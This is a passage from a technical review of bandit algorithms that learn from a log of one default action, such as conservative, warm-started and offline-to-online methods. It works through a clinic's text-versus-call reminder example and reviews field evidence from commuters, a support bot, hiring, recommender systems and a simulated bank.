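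In the clinic's linear model, the mean is θ₁ for a text and θ₁ + θ₂ for a call. With α = 0.1, the quantity to estimate is 0.1 · θ₁ + θ₂, but θ₂ can't be estimated from a log that contains only texts.

A further change reduced the 92% to 12%. After each outcome, the algorithm re-estimates all its past decisions together, so that early pessimistic estimates do not permanently use up the budget. Its average reward was 1.9% above the default's. An algorithm that did not enforce the cap reached 2.7% but exceeded the cap in 16% of runs. Cheng assumed that the linear model was correct and that rewards did not drift, and did not test the method on live decisions.

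*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the idea to choices in which the learner shows two items and sees only which one people prefer. In one of its experiments, the uncapped algorithm was below the required level for about the first 190 rounds. The capped algorithm stayed above that level on average, but had 2.69 times the uncapped algorithm's regret. Always choosing the default led to 2.47 times the capped algorithm's regret. The experiment used tuned settings that the theory does not cover.

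A 10% cap allows the clinic to lose 600 attended appointments in 10,000 and 6,000 in 100,000, so some organisations may want to limit the loss to a fixed amount instead. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out this growth and explains why a fixed limit is hard to meet under bandit feedback. If the loss against a default that always takes the same action must stay below a constant, however long the horizon, then regret against other actions grows linearly in the worst case.

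*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) comes close to a fixed limit, with a loss that grows only logarithmically. But its method needs a default policy that already gives the actions some probability, so following it also produces data on them. A clinic that texts everybody has no such policy. *SHPRR* (2026) caps the actual loss at a fixed amount while an algorithm searches for the best alternative. But it assumes that this alternative is at least as good as the default, which is what the clinic is trying to find out.

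### Individual patients and rare harms

A cap on total losses does not protect any particular patient. Suppose one patient in 20 is hard of hearing, and calls bring in 20% of these patients and 70% of the others. The average after a call is 67.5%, so each call adds to the true budget and the clinic ends up calling everybody. Attendance among patients who are hard of hearing falls from 60% to 20%, and the cap never limits the calls. A contextual algorithm could learn to text these patients if the clinic records hearing loss, but the cap would still allow gains among other patients to offset losses among them.

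Takemura (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits*, argues that safety and fairness often require good enough rewards in every round. Several papers therefore replace the cap on total losses with a *stage-wise* constraint. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), each round's expected reward must be at least (1 − α) times the default's. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study stage-wise constraints that must hold with high probability and in expectation. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends stage-wise constraints to several learners that work together.

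Under a stage-wise rule, the clinic could never choose a call outright, because an untried call might have a mean of 0 and attendance after earlier texts can't offset that loss. The clinic could still assign calls at random. If each patient has a 10% chance of a call, expected attendance is at least 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 for a patient who would attend after a text with probability 0.60. All patients face the same risk before the draw, but a patient who then gets a call has no further protection.

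Rare, severe harm is a separate problem. Suppose that in one call out of 5,000, a violent partner answers and learns of an appointment that the patient had kept secret. Attendance figures would hardly change, and a trial of 100 calls would have a 98% chance of including no such case. The clinic could score the event as −100, but the algorithm would then have to allow for a reward of −100 from any untried call. If each text adds 0.06 to the loss allowance, the algorithm would have to send about 1,700 texts before it could make the first call.

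## How should the default's record be used once exploration starts?

A log can't offset losses during a trial, but it can improve the estimates that determine which reminder the next patient gets. Before the trial begins, the clinic can use its 10,000 logged texts to estimate how often patients attend after a text. How an algorithm should use that estimate depends on how many decisions remain and on whether patients still respond to texts as they used to.

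### Warm starts

A *warm start* treats the logged observations as if the algorithm had made them itself. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed three bandit algorithms that use past data. They proved that regret can fall from logarithmic to constant if the log's length grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

The benefit depends on which actions the log contains. Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Replay*, prove that the regret of a warm-started UCB algorithm over T decisions is at most of order

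Σ max{ 0, ln T/Δₐ − Hₐ · Δₐ }, with the sum over the inferior actions a.

Here Hₐ is the number of logged observations of action a, and Δₐ is the gap between its mean reward and that of the best action. If calls bring in 70% of patients, the text is the inferior action. With T = 10,000, ln T/Δ is 92 and H · Δ is 1,000, so the bound falls to zero. If calls bring in 50%, the call is the inferior action. It has no logged observations, so H is 0 and the bound stays at 92. Logged data on the best action do not lower this bound.

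We can check this with the UCB rule from the clinic's earlier trial, which had δ = 0.001:

| UCB over the next 10,000 appointments | Loss if calls bring in 50% | Loss if calls bring in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the log | 27 | 27 |
| With a warm start | 29 | Less than 1 |

So the log helps only if calls are better than texts. If they are worse, the warm start does slight harm, mostly early on. Without the log, both actions start with wide confidence bounds, and UCB makes only about 100 calls in the first 500 appointments. With the log, the upper bound for texts is low from the start, so UCB begins with about 270 calls in a row, as in the earlier trial.

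*Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations with ten actions. When the gap was only 0.1, warm-started UCB could do worse than UCB without a log, because the logged data had lowered the best action's upper bound too far.

Their version of Thompson sampling does benefit from data on the best action, because Thompson sampling loses reward when its random draw for that action is too low. After 10,000 logged texts, the draws for texts stay close to 0.60, so this rarely happens if texts are best.

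### Artificial Replay

Banerjee and colleagues propose reading the log only on request. When the algorithm proposes an action, the clinic checks for an unused logged observation of that action. If there is one, the algorithm learns from it and makes a new proposal for the same patient. Otherwise, the clinic carries out the action.

Their example is a UCB algorithm whose upper bounds start at 1 and never rise. Its bonus, √(2 ln T/n), is wider than the clinic's. If it breaks the first tie in favour of texts, it reads 116 logged texts before their upper bound falls below 1. It then proposes a call, which has to be made to a real patient because the log contains no calls.

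If calls bring in 70%, the algorithm reads only about 900 of the 10,000 logged texts over the whole horizon. If calls bring in 50%, it reads the entire log and makes about 900 calls before it sends its first real text.

A full warm start would make exactly the same choices as replay. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the two have identical regret for any algorithm with a property they call *independence of irrelevant data*, which means that more data on unrelated actions would not change the action the algorithm is about to take. Thompson sampling lacks this property, but replay still worked well with it in their experiments.

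Replay therefore saves computing time, but it does not reduce the number of patients who must get a call. The time saved matters for a website with billions of records but hardly for a clinic with 10,000.

### Optimism and pessimism

Both methods assume that the clinic wants to explore, but exploring may be a mistake if only a few decisions remain. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares UCB with its pessimistic counterpart, LCB, which takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound.

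For the clinic, the lower bound is 0.58 for a text and 0 for a call. LCB sends a text, which leaves the lower bound for calls at 0, so it keeps sending texts forever. UCB makes a call because the upper bound is 1 for a call and 0.62 for a text. It does this even if the next patient is the last and nobody can benefit from the result.

Sentenac and colleagues measure each algorithm against both the best action, as in ordinary regret, and the logging policy, which for the clinic means texting everybody.

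- Against the best action, LCB can do very badly. If some action has no logged data, its worst-case regret over T decisions is at least 0.07 · T.
- Against the logging policy, UCB can do badly. When the log contains one action out of K and the horizon is at most K times the log's length, its worst-case loss is at least √(KT)/10. For the clinic's next 10,000 appointments that is 14 attended appointments. LCB loses none, because it does what the clinic has always done.

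Over a long enough horizon, UCB is the better choice by both standards in the analysis. Over a short horizon, LCB is better if the log covers the actions unevenly.

How much could a longer log help? Theorem 2 of the same paper gives a lower limit on the worst-case regret of any algorithm:

R(T) ≥ (T/31) · √( max over J of |J| / (T − 1 + Σ mⱼ) ).

J can be any group of actions, |J| is the number of actions in it, and Σ mⱼ is the number of times they occur in the log. If the log contains only the default, we can let J be the K − 1 alternatives. Each of them has mⱼ = 0, so

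R(T) ≥ (T/31) · √( (K − 1)/(T − 1) ) ≥ √( (K − 1) · T ) / 31.

The limit does not depend on the length of the log. With K = 2 and T = 10,000, it is 3.2 attended appointments, whether the clinic has logged a thousand texts or a billion. If a log of 1,000,000 reminders were half texts and half calls, the limit would fall to about 0.45.

In the worst case behind the limit, the alternative differs from the default by only about 0.7 percentage points, which is too little for the clinic to tell reliably which is better over 10,000 appointments. UCB's worst-case regret matches the limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so no other way of using the log could do much better in the worst case.

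### The OTO algorithm

Sentenac and colleagues combine the two approaches in an algorithm called OTO, for "offline to online". It follows UCB while it has enough budget and LCB otherwise. OTO is based on Conservative UCB, but it can use its budget before it has accumulated it.

The budget depends on two quantities. One is

β = (Σ √mᵢ / m) · √( 2 ln(K/δ) ),

where mᵢ is the number of logged observations of action i and m is the total. It measures how uncertain the logging policy's mean reward is. With K = 2, δ = 0.001 and 10,000 logged texts, β is 0.039. The other is the benchmark γ, which equals the best lower bound at the start minus αβ. The organisation chooses α, and a larger value permits more exploration. With α = 1, γ is 0.5805 − 0.0390 = 0.5415.

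Before each decision t, OTO adds up three amounts:

1. For every action it has taken on UCB's advice, the action's current lower bound minus γ.
2. The lower bound of the action that UCB now proposes, minus γ.
3. αβ for every decision in which it has followed LCB, and αβ for every decision still to come after this one.

If the total is above zero, OTO does what UCB proposes. Otherwise it does what LCB proposes.

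Suppose the clinic knows its horizon, T patients, and the confidence interval for an untried action runs from 0 to 1. UCB proposes a call for the first patient. The first amount is 0, the second is 0 − 0.5415, and the third is 0.039 · (T − 1). With 15 patients, the third amount is 0.546 and the total is 0.0045, so OTO makes the call. With 14 patients, the third amount is 0.507 and the total is −0.0345, so OTO sends a text.

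In that case it will never make a call. Each text adds one to the number of past decisions that followed LCB and subtracts one from the number of decisions to come, so the total stays the same.

A longer horizon allows more calls. As long as the lower bound for calls is 0, OTO can call about one in 15 of the patients in the whole horizon. The table's figures are for the case where observed attendance after calls stays close to the true rate.

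| Horizon | Calls if they bring in 50% | Calls if they bring in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | About 6 | About 6 |
| 1,000 | About 170 | Nearly all |
| 10,000 | About 290 | Nearly all |

At 10,000 appointments the budget never runs out, and OTO behaves like warm-started UCB.

With 1,000,000 logged texts at the same rate, β shrinks to 0.0039 and γ rises to 0.594. OTO then makes a first call only if the horizon is at least 154. With 1,000 appointments to come, it would make only about six calls, even if calls bring in 70%.

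This extra caution comes from the aim of staying close to the logging policy. LCB is guaranteed to match that policy only to within about β per decision, and OTO permits a loss of similar size. The permitted loss shrinks as the log gives a more precise estimate of the logging policy's reward.

This reasoning is weak for a clinic that has only sent texts, because LCB would match the old policy exactly and a longer log of texts adds no information about calls. The clinic can offset the effect by raising α. With α = 10 and 1,000,000 logged texts, the threshold is 16 appointments.

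If the clinic doesn't know its horizon, OTO starts with a guess of two decisions and doubles the guess whenever it runs out. With 10,000 logged texts and the same settings, the first call goes to the ninth patient.

Theorem 1 gives two guarantees for a known horizon T, both of which hold with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ. Compared with the logging policy, OTO loses at most (1 + α)βt over the first t decisions. Compared with the best action, its regret is at most

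Σ Δᵢ · max{ 0, 4 ln(K/δ)/Δᵢ² − mᵢ } + 12K ln(K/δ)/(αβ) + K.

The first term of the regret bound is close to UCB's bound, and the second is the regret added by the budget. When only the default has been logged, the second term grows with the square root of the number of entries in the log.

With δ = 0.001, the probability 1 − 2Tδ reaches zero at 500 appointments, so a longer trial needs a smaller δ. Sentenac and colleagues use δ = 1/T² in their experiments with a known horizon. With this δ and 10,000 appointments, the first guarantee limits the loss only to about 1,200 attended appointments, which is more than the clinic would lose by calling everybody at a 50% success rate. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing algorithms than for predicting the clinic's losses.

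Their simulations used 20 actions, ten of which were logged 200 times each. In one problem, the logged actions had a mean of 0.5 and the others 0.25, and LCB did best. In another, one of the unlogged actions had a mean of 0.75. LCB still did better than UCB over 200 decisions, but UCB did better over 2,000. OTO started by exploring in every case and later switched to LCB, except over 2,000 decisions with the better unlogged action, where it kept following UCB.

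A second experiment is closer to the clinic's situation, because a single default produced the whole log. Sentenac and colleagues used public data on mobile ads from the company Avazu. They let one prediction model choose 30,000 ads, then trained new models on the results. The bandit algorithms had to choose among the old model and six new ones.

Choosing the model with the best score on held-out records from the log gave consistently poor results, because the old model had selected those records and they did not represent the ads that a new model would choose from. LCB earned more clicks than UCB over 3,000 decisions, but UCB earned more over 300,000 if one of the new models was better than the old one. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better of the two in each case.

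### Linear models

The lower limit above treats the actions as unrelated. If they share parameters, the clinic can learn something about the others from a log of one action. *Online Pricing with Offline Data* (Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019) studies sellers with past sales data, including sellers who have only charged one price. It shows that the lowest achievable regret depends on the number of past sales and on where the old price lies. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, sales at the old price fix one point on the line. The seller then only has to learn the slope, which still requires trying another price.

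*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends OTO to the linear model. Its algorithm, LinOtO, also uses a budget to switch between an optimistic and a pessimistic action. For n decisions, d features and m logged observations, LinOtO's loss against the logged actions' average reward is at most of order n · d/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret against the best action is comparable to linear UCB's regret plus a term that hardly grows with n.

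The analysis assumes that the matrix V₀ = Σ mₐ · a aᵀ, summed over the logged actions, is invertible. This requires the feature vectors of the logged actions to span the feature space. With the features used earlier, a text is (1, 0) and a call is (1, 1). The clinic logged only texts, so its matrix has 10,000 in the top-left corner and zeros everywhere else. It has no inverse because, as before, no record depends on the effect of a live conversation.

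Chandak and colleagues suggest adding a small number to the diagonal when the matrix has no inverse. If the clinic adds 0.0001, it can compute the formula, but the added number provides no information about calls. The uncertainty measure used in the regret bound is then 100 for a call and 0.01 for a text.

The simulations used 100 actions with 20 features each, and the log contained only ten inferior actions. Ten actions cannot cover 20 directions, so these experiments also needed the correction. Over 1,000 decisions, LinOtO stayed close to the pessimistic algorithm. Over 8,000 decisions, it explored enough to find better actions, while the pessimistic algorithm's regret kept growing linearly. Each result is an average over only five runs.

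### Logs that no longer match the present

All these methods assume that patients respond to texts as they did when the log was recorded. Suppose texts now bring in only 50% of patients, because many have stopped reading them, and calls would bring in 55%. UCB without the log would lose about 38 attended appointments over the next 10,000. With a warm start it would lose about 280, because the 10,000 outdated records would inflate its average for texts through thousands of appointments.

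Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that an algorithm cannot determine for itself whether to rely on the log without taking a risk. Suppose texts still bring in 60% and calls bring in 70%. An algorithm that relies on the log can improve on plain UCB by sending very few texts. But the log would be the same if texts had since improved to 72%, and an algorithm that sends so few texts would be unlikely to detect the change. The proof uses differences that shrink as the horizon grows. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a similar result for trials that aim only to identify the best action.

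Cheung and Lyu solve this by having the organisation state a limit V on how far each action's mean reward may have moved. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two upper bounds for each action and uses the lower one. One bound uses only new data. The other also uses the log, and adds V in proportion to the log's share of the data.

In the example with outdated texts, V = 0.1 would be just large enough. The bound that includes the log would start at about 0.72. After about 80 new texts, the bound from new data alone would be lower, and the clinic would lose about as much as it would without the log.

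A large V also reduces the benefit of an accurate log. For an inferior action with H logged observations, the reduction in the regret bound is

H · Δ · max{ 0, 1 − ω/Δ }², with ω = V + (old mean − present mean).

If attendance is still 60% after texts and is 70% after calls, Δ is 0.1. With V = 0.05, the reduction is 250, more than the 92 needed to bring the main term to zero. With V = 0.1, the reduction is 0. To benefit from an accurate log, the clinic must therefore be sure that attendance after texts has changed by less than the difference it hopes to find. If calls are the worse action, V does not affect the bound, because H is 0.

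The clinic can roughly estimate V from how much attendance after texts has varied from year to year in its log, although the next change could be larger. In Cheung and Lyu's simulations with four actions, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and about as well as plain UCB when V was large.

Li and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling to the same problem. For each action, their algorithm takes the median of three numbers: the average of the new data, a random draw based on the new data, and a random draw based on both the new data and the log. If the log is badly out of date, the third number will usually be far from the other two, so the median will be one of those two. This method also needs a limit V. In simulations with a misleading log, it had lower regret than MIN-UCB.

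The log can also help without such a limit. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) uses a model's predictions alongside the real outcomes of the trial. Because the algorithm has both for the same cases, it can estimate how closely they are related, and the predictions help even if they are biased.

The clinic could train such a model on its texted patients and use it to predict attendance for the patients it calls. Suppose the average prediction is 0.63 for the called patients and 0.60 for all patients. Then the called patients were probably more reliable than usual, and the clinic should lower its estimate for calls. This correction makes the estimate more precise, but the clinic still has to call patients to learn how well calls work.

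## What happened when exploration was tried in practice?

Evidence on how trials of untried actions have gone comes from London commuters, a Microsoft chatbot, a large firm's job applicants, several recommender systems and a simulated bank. None of these cases had a log exactly like the clinic's, and some had a much richer one.

### Commuters forced off their usual route

A commuter who takes the same route every morning has a record of only that route. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, so many commuters had to try another route. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to see who returned to their old route afterwards. They followed 18,113 people who used the network in the morning rush hour on every normal working day over four weeks, and on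 at least one of the strike days.

Some people would have changed their route that month anyway. The study therefore compares commuters whom the strike disrupted with commuters whom it did not, before and after, a method called difference-in-differences. It fits the equation

usual(i, t) = αᵢ + β · after(t) + γ · after(t) · forced(i) + error.

Here usual(i, t) is 1 if commuter i makes their usual journey on day t and 0 otherwise. The term αᵢ is how often commuter i normally makes that journey, β is the change after the strike among commuters it did not disrupt, and γ is the additional change among those it forced to experiment. If the strike had no lasting effect, γ would be zero.

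The records show only where a passenger enters and leaves the network, so it is hard to tell whom the strike affected. Larcom and colleagues tried several definitions of an affected passenger. They also looked separately at 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey on all ten mornings the study checked before the strike, and counted how many made a different one on 14 February.

| Definition of a forced commuter | Extra fall in use of the old route | Extra switchers among very regular commuters |
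|---|---|---|
| Left their usual route during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Usual entry or exit station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Unusually long or short journey during the strike | 1.1 to 2.1 points | 1.2 to 2.8 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the figure of about 5%. Under the other definitions, commuters classed as undisrupted also used their old routes less after the strike, probably because the strike had closed stations where many of them change trains. But leaving a usual route during a strike is partly a choice, and people who like trying new routes may be more likely both to leave their old route and to stay off it afterward. The 2.6% is less open to this objection because commuters don't choose which stations close, although it is probably too low. A range of 3% to 5% seems reasonable.

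The forced commuters' journeys became about 20 seconds shorter relative to other people's, out of an average of 32 minutes. That average includes everyone who went back to their old route. More than half of the difference came from the other commuters slowing down, so the estimate is accurate only if the forced commuters would otherwise have slowed down just as much.

During the strike, each forced commuter lost about 4.5 minutes per journey, or 18 minutes over two days. At 40 seconds saved per day, the group would make up that loss in 27 working days. The data cover only six working days after the strike, so this estimate assumes that people kept their new routes.

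One reason commuters had not found these routes before is that the Underground map distorts distances. In most of the study's comparisons, the lasting effect was larger in areas where the map is more misleading. Larcom and colleagues also estimate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380 to a commuter. Trying another route for one morning would have to cost more than that to justify never doing it, so they conclude that people experiment too little. In the abstract of the 2017 journal version, they are slightly more cautious, writing that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

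An individual commuter's situation closely resembles the clinic case. But a commuter can also check a journey planner or ask a colleague, and would lose a few minutes from a bad choice rather than miss a medical appointment.

### A support bot with one answer per question

Microsoft's support bot answers customers' questions about products such as Windows and Xbox. For each question, hand-written rules and machine-learning models selected one "best" action, such as starting a troubleshooting dialogue or asking what the customer meant. The log contained many actions overall but only one for any given question, so it could not show whether another action would have worked better.

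*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft added randomness to this system. The team started with epsilon-greedy, which is easy to add to existing rules. They then had trouble using the resulting log to evaluate new policies, because epsilon-greedy gives every action except the rule's choice the same tiny probability, and inverse propensity scoring turns tiny probabilities into huge weights.

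They measure the damage with the *effective sample size*,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of record i. Suppose the clinic has a text and 19 versions of a call, and uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Each version of the call has a propensity of 0.1/20 = 0.005. Now the clinic wants to evaluate a policy that texts half of its patients and gives each of the others a particular version. A log of 10,000 appointments would contain only about 25 matching calls, each with a weight of 200, and its effective sample size would be about 100. This is the same 1% that Karampatziakis and colleagues calculate for a similar case.

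They solved this by randomising mainly among plausible answers. They ranked the candidates by a rough score, kept the rule's choice at the top and gave each rank a fixed weight. With weights of 8, 1 and 1, for example, the rule's choice has a probability of 0.8 and the next two have 0.1 each. The resulting estimates were much more precise. They also penalised new policies for differing greatly from the one that produced the log, which could make the effective sample five times larger with little effect on the average reward.

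Two other problems came from the surrounding software:

- **Rules that overrode the algorithm.** Other components sometimes removed candidates, skipped the algorithm or replaced its choice. When they replaced it, the log could still record the final action, but it was hard to work out the correct probability of that action. Microsoft kept the rules that mattered to the business, such as connecting customers to a person when they ask for one. It turned many of the others into a starting policy that the algorithm could depart from.
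- **A blank user ID.** Customers expect the same question to get the same answer twice, so the software seeded its random choice with the user's ID and the question. Then the ID began arriving empty for a large share of users, and estimates from the log stopped matching live results.

With a blank ID, an organisation may think it is randomising when it is not. The seed then depends only on the question, so everyone who types the same words gets the same answer. For those users, the log again contains one action per question, even though the recorded propensities still describe a random choice. Microsoft later added statistical tests to detect such failures. The clinic could similarly check, for each kind of patient, that a planned 5% of calls makes up about 5% of the log.

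Karampatziakis and colleagues write that the project improved "key business metrics" and that carefully controlled exploration caused no drop they could distinguish from normal fluctuations. They give no figures for either claim, so the paper is better evidence about how exploration goes wrong than about how much it helps.

### Job applicants whom a firm seldom interviewed

A company that rejects an applicant before the interview never learns how it would have gone. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this problem using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without interviewing them, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

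In bandit terms, the firm has two possible actions for each applicant, interview or reject. The reward is 1 if the firm makes an offer after the interview and the applicant accepts. Rejecting an applicant has a known reward of zero, so the firm only has to learn about interviews. Its log contains thousands of interviews, but few with some kinds of applicants.

The study trained its algorithms on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among 39,947 later applicants. It compares the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms:

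- The supervised learning model is greedy and picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Many firms train such a model once and leave it alone, but the one in the study updates itself after every 100 applicants. The published comparison does not include a static model.
- The UCB algorithm adds a bonus, much like LinUCB's, for applicants who differ from those in its data.

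All three had to choose the same number of people, about 2,275.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning, updated | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB algorithm's data, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, which was still higher than the recruiters' share. A supervised model with a quota that matched the applicant pool had a hiring rate of about 10%, no better than the recruiters'.

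The recruiters' 10% was observed. The other two figures are estimates, because the algorithms often chose applicants whom nobody had interviewed. Li and colleagues judged these applicants by similar ones who did get an interview, using inverse propensity scoring with propensities estimated by a model of the recruiters' decisions. Every applicant the algorithms chose had an estimated chance of an interview above zero, so the log had the support this method needs, unlike the clinic's.

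The method also assumes that recruiters know nothing relevant beyond what is in the data. If they could spot weak applicants in some other way, the applicants they chose to interview would be better than their records indicate, and the estimates would be too high. Li and colleagues could test this because the firm assigns applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters are stricter than others. If recruiters had such knowledge, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should do better in interviews, but they did not.

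Two further checks rely less on estimated propensities. In one, the study took the people who had been interviewed and selected the top half according to each algorithm and according to a model of the recruiters' preferences. The firm had hired about 17% of the people selected only by an algorithm and 6% to 7% of those selected only by the recruiter model.

The other check uses data on people who got an interview only because their recruiter happened to be lenient. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. With standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, that difference could be due to chance.

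The large rise in the hiring rate came from better prediction, since the model that never explored had the highest estimated hiring rate. Exploration changed who got an interview. It should also improve later predictions, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months of data. They saw learning only in a simulation where one group's success rate rose to 100%. When that group was Black applicants, UCB detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, because the supervised model chose so few of them.

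The study's design may explain the lack of learning. Neither algorithm ran live, so each could learn about an applicant only if a real recruiter had also chosen that person. With less new data, UCB's bonuses shrink more slowly than they would in real use. The 24.3% may therefore be higher than a live system would have sustained.

### News articles and videos without a track record

Recommender systems face a version of the clinic's problem because a new article or video has no record. An early and influential test used Yahoo's front page, where the site had to choose which article to feature from a changing pool maintained by editors. In 2010, Li and colleagues compared several bandit algorithms on about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. LinUCB, which takes the reader's characteristics into account, got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy algorithm that ignored them.

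That figure combines two improvements, which the table separates by showing clicks as a multiple of what random choice would get. The clicks counted are from the main part of the site, which always showed the article that looked best so far, while the algorithms explored on a separate share of the traffic.

| Algorithm | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ignoring the reader | 1.60 | 1.23 |
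| UCB, ignoring the reader | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| Epsilon-greedy, using reader characteristics | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB, with some coefficients shared between articles | 1.73 | 1.48 |

With all the data, using reader characteristics improved epsilon-greedy by 10.8%. Switching from epsilon-greedy to LinUCB added only another 1.5%. Without reader characteristics, UCB was no better than epsilon-greedy. Most of the 12.5% gain therefore came from prediction.

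The results were different when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, using reader characteristics alone gained 2.3%, while LinUCB gained 12.0% and its shared version 20.1%. Careful exploration also lost fewer clicks during learning. On the traffic set aside for exploration, UCB got 18.3% more clicks than epsilon-greedy when neither used reader characteristics and both used all the data.

These results come from replay on a log in which Yahoo had chosen articles uniformly at random, the opposite of a log that contains only a default action. Every learning algorithm in the comparison also explored to some extent, so the study does not measure what Yahoo would have lost by not exploring at all.

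That loss is hard to measure. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary tests of exploration often show no effect or a negative one. They worked on a short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary test, half of the users might see some little-known videos while the other half see only the usual recommendations. If the first group discovers a good video, the system starts recommending it to the second group as well. Both groups then benefit from the discovery, though only the first had to see the little-known videos that turned out to be bad, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the benefit.

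Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. One group saw only one set of videos, chosen by the existing system. Another group saw only a different set, with some places reserved for new and little-known videos. Each group's share of users matched its share of videos, for example 5% of users with 5% of videos, so that each video got as much exploration as it would in a full launch.

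They then counted successful videos, starting only after a video had left the exploration programme and had to compete normally, so that the extra exposure itself would not count as success. Within seven days, 119% more videos in the group with exploration had passed 100 positive interactions. Over three months, about 50% more had passed 10,000, and the increase was similar at one million and ten million. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos of minor interest.

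Having more videos succeed does not necessarily make users more satisfied, so Su and colleagues tested this link separately. For four weeks, they removed a random share of videos for some users and counted how many satisfied users came back each day. They conclude that a larger stock of discoverable videos improves the experience in the long term. No single experiment covers both links in the argument, from exploration to more videos and from more videos to happier users.

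*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) refines the method and partly disputes it. It also divides both users and items. Its system became more selective about which users should see an unproven item. It showed such items 20% less often, yet users were more satisfied with them and the number of items it could recommend grew. Because this compares two ways of exploring, it shows that a system can explore while showing unproven items less often, but it doesn't measure how much better exploring is than not exploring.

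*PinEqualizer* (2026), from Pinterest, argues that a test on 5% of the content cannot show how users would react to all of it, and that the restriction makes the service worse. Pinterest instead removed fresh content for one group of users and an equal amount of randomly chosen content for another. Over the long term, fresh content's benefit to user retention outweighed its short-term harm. This is more direct evidence than the two-step argument because the experiment tracked the users themselves.

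Neither a new video nor an untried call has any outcomes yet, but these systems can often predict how a new video will do from its similarity to millions of others. The clinic has little basis for such a prediction because it has only ever used one kind of reminder.

### A simulated bank

The studies so far don't show what the untried actions would have achieved in every case, but a simulation can. *SimBank* (De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bank that processes loan applications. It can calculate the profit from each application under every possible decision, so the researchers could check exactly how good a learned policy was.

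The researchers generated logs of 100,000 applications and varied the share handled with randomly chosen actions rather than the bank's ordinary rules. One decision was when to contact headquarters. Doing so is costly, but waiting too long causes delays. They trained a neural network to predict profit from the application and the action, as in the direct method described earlier. The bank then used these predictions to choose the action.

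| Share of the log that followed the bank's rules | Profit compared with the bank's own rules |
|---|---|
| None, all actions random | +69% |
| 99.9% | +5% |

The same method lost nearly all its advantage when only about 100 of the 100,000 applications had random actions. The results also became erratic, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points over five runs. But performance stayed roughly the same as long as at least 5% of the applications had random actions, so about 5,000 random cases were almost as useful as 100,000.

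Choosing randomly for every application reduced profit by 23.5%, so doing it for those 5,000 cases, 5% of the total, would reduce profit by about 1.2%. In this simulation, that would pay for itself very quickly. The 69% figure is weak evidence about real banks, because the researchers also wrote the rules the algorithm was compared against. Results for setting interest rates did not show the same steady decline when the share of random cases fell.

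De Moor and colleagues also tested RealCause, a popular tool that learns from a log to generate the outcomes of actions not taken. Researchers often use these generated outcomes to judge new policies. When RealCause learned from random data, it ranked the methods correctly. When it learned from the log with 99.9% ordinary decisions, it went badly wrong:

| Policy | True change in profit | Change according to RealCause |
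|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −24% | +9% |
| Neural network | +5% | −1% |
| Method that itself uses RealCause | +20% | +225% |

An analyst with only the log would have preferred random choice to the neural network, although random choice loses money. The most exaggerated estimate was for a method trained with RealCause, so the same errors affected both the policy and its evaluation.

Even the 99.9% log contains two kinds of variation that the clinic's lacks. The bank's rules treat different applications differently, and about 100 cases are still random.

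### Exploration or better prediction?

A gain comes from exploration if it disappears when the organisation stops trying uncertain actions but keeps the same prediction method. By that standard, the studies give different answers:

| Study | Starting record | Source of the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larcom and colleagues, commuters | Close to one action per person | Exploration, since the strike involved no new prediction method |
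| Karampatziakis and colleagues, support bot | One action per question | Unclear, because the paper gives no figures |
| Li and colleagues, hiring | Two actions, with few interviews for some groups | Prediction for the hiring rate, exploration for the mix of applicants |
| Li and colleagues, Yahoo | All actions, at random | Mostly prediction, but more from exploration when data were scarce |
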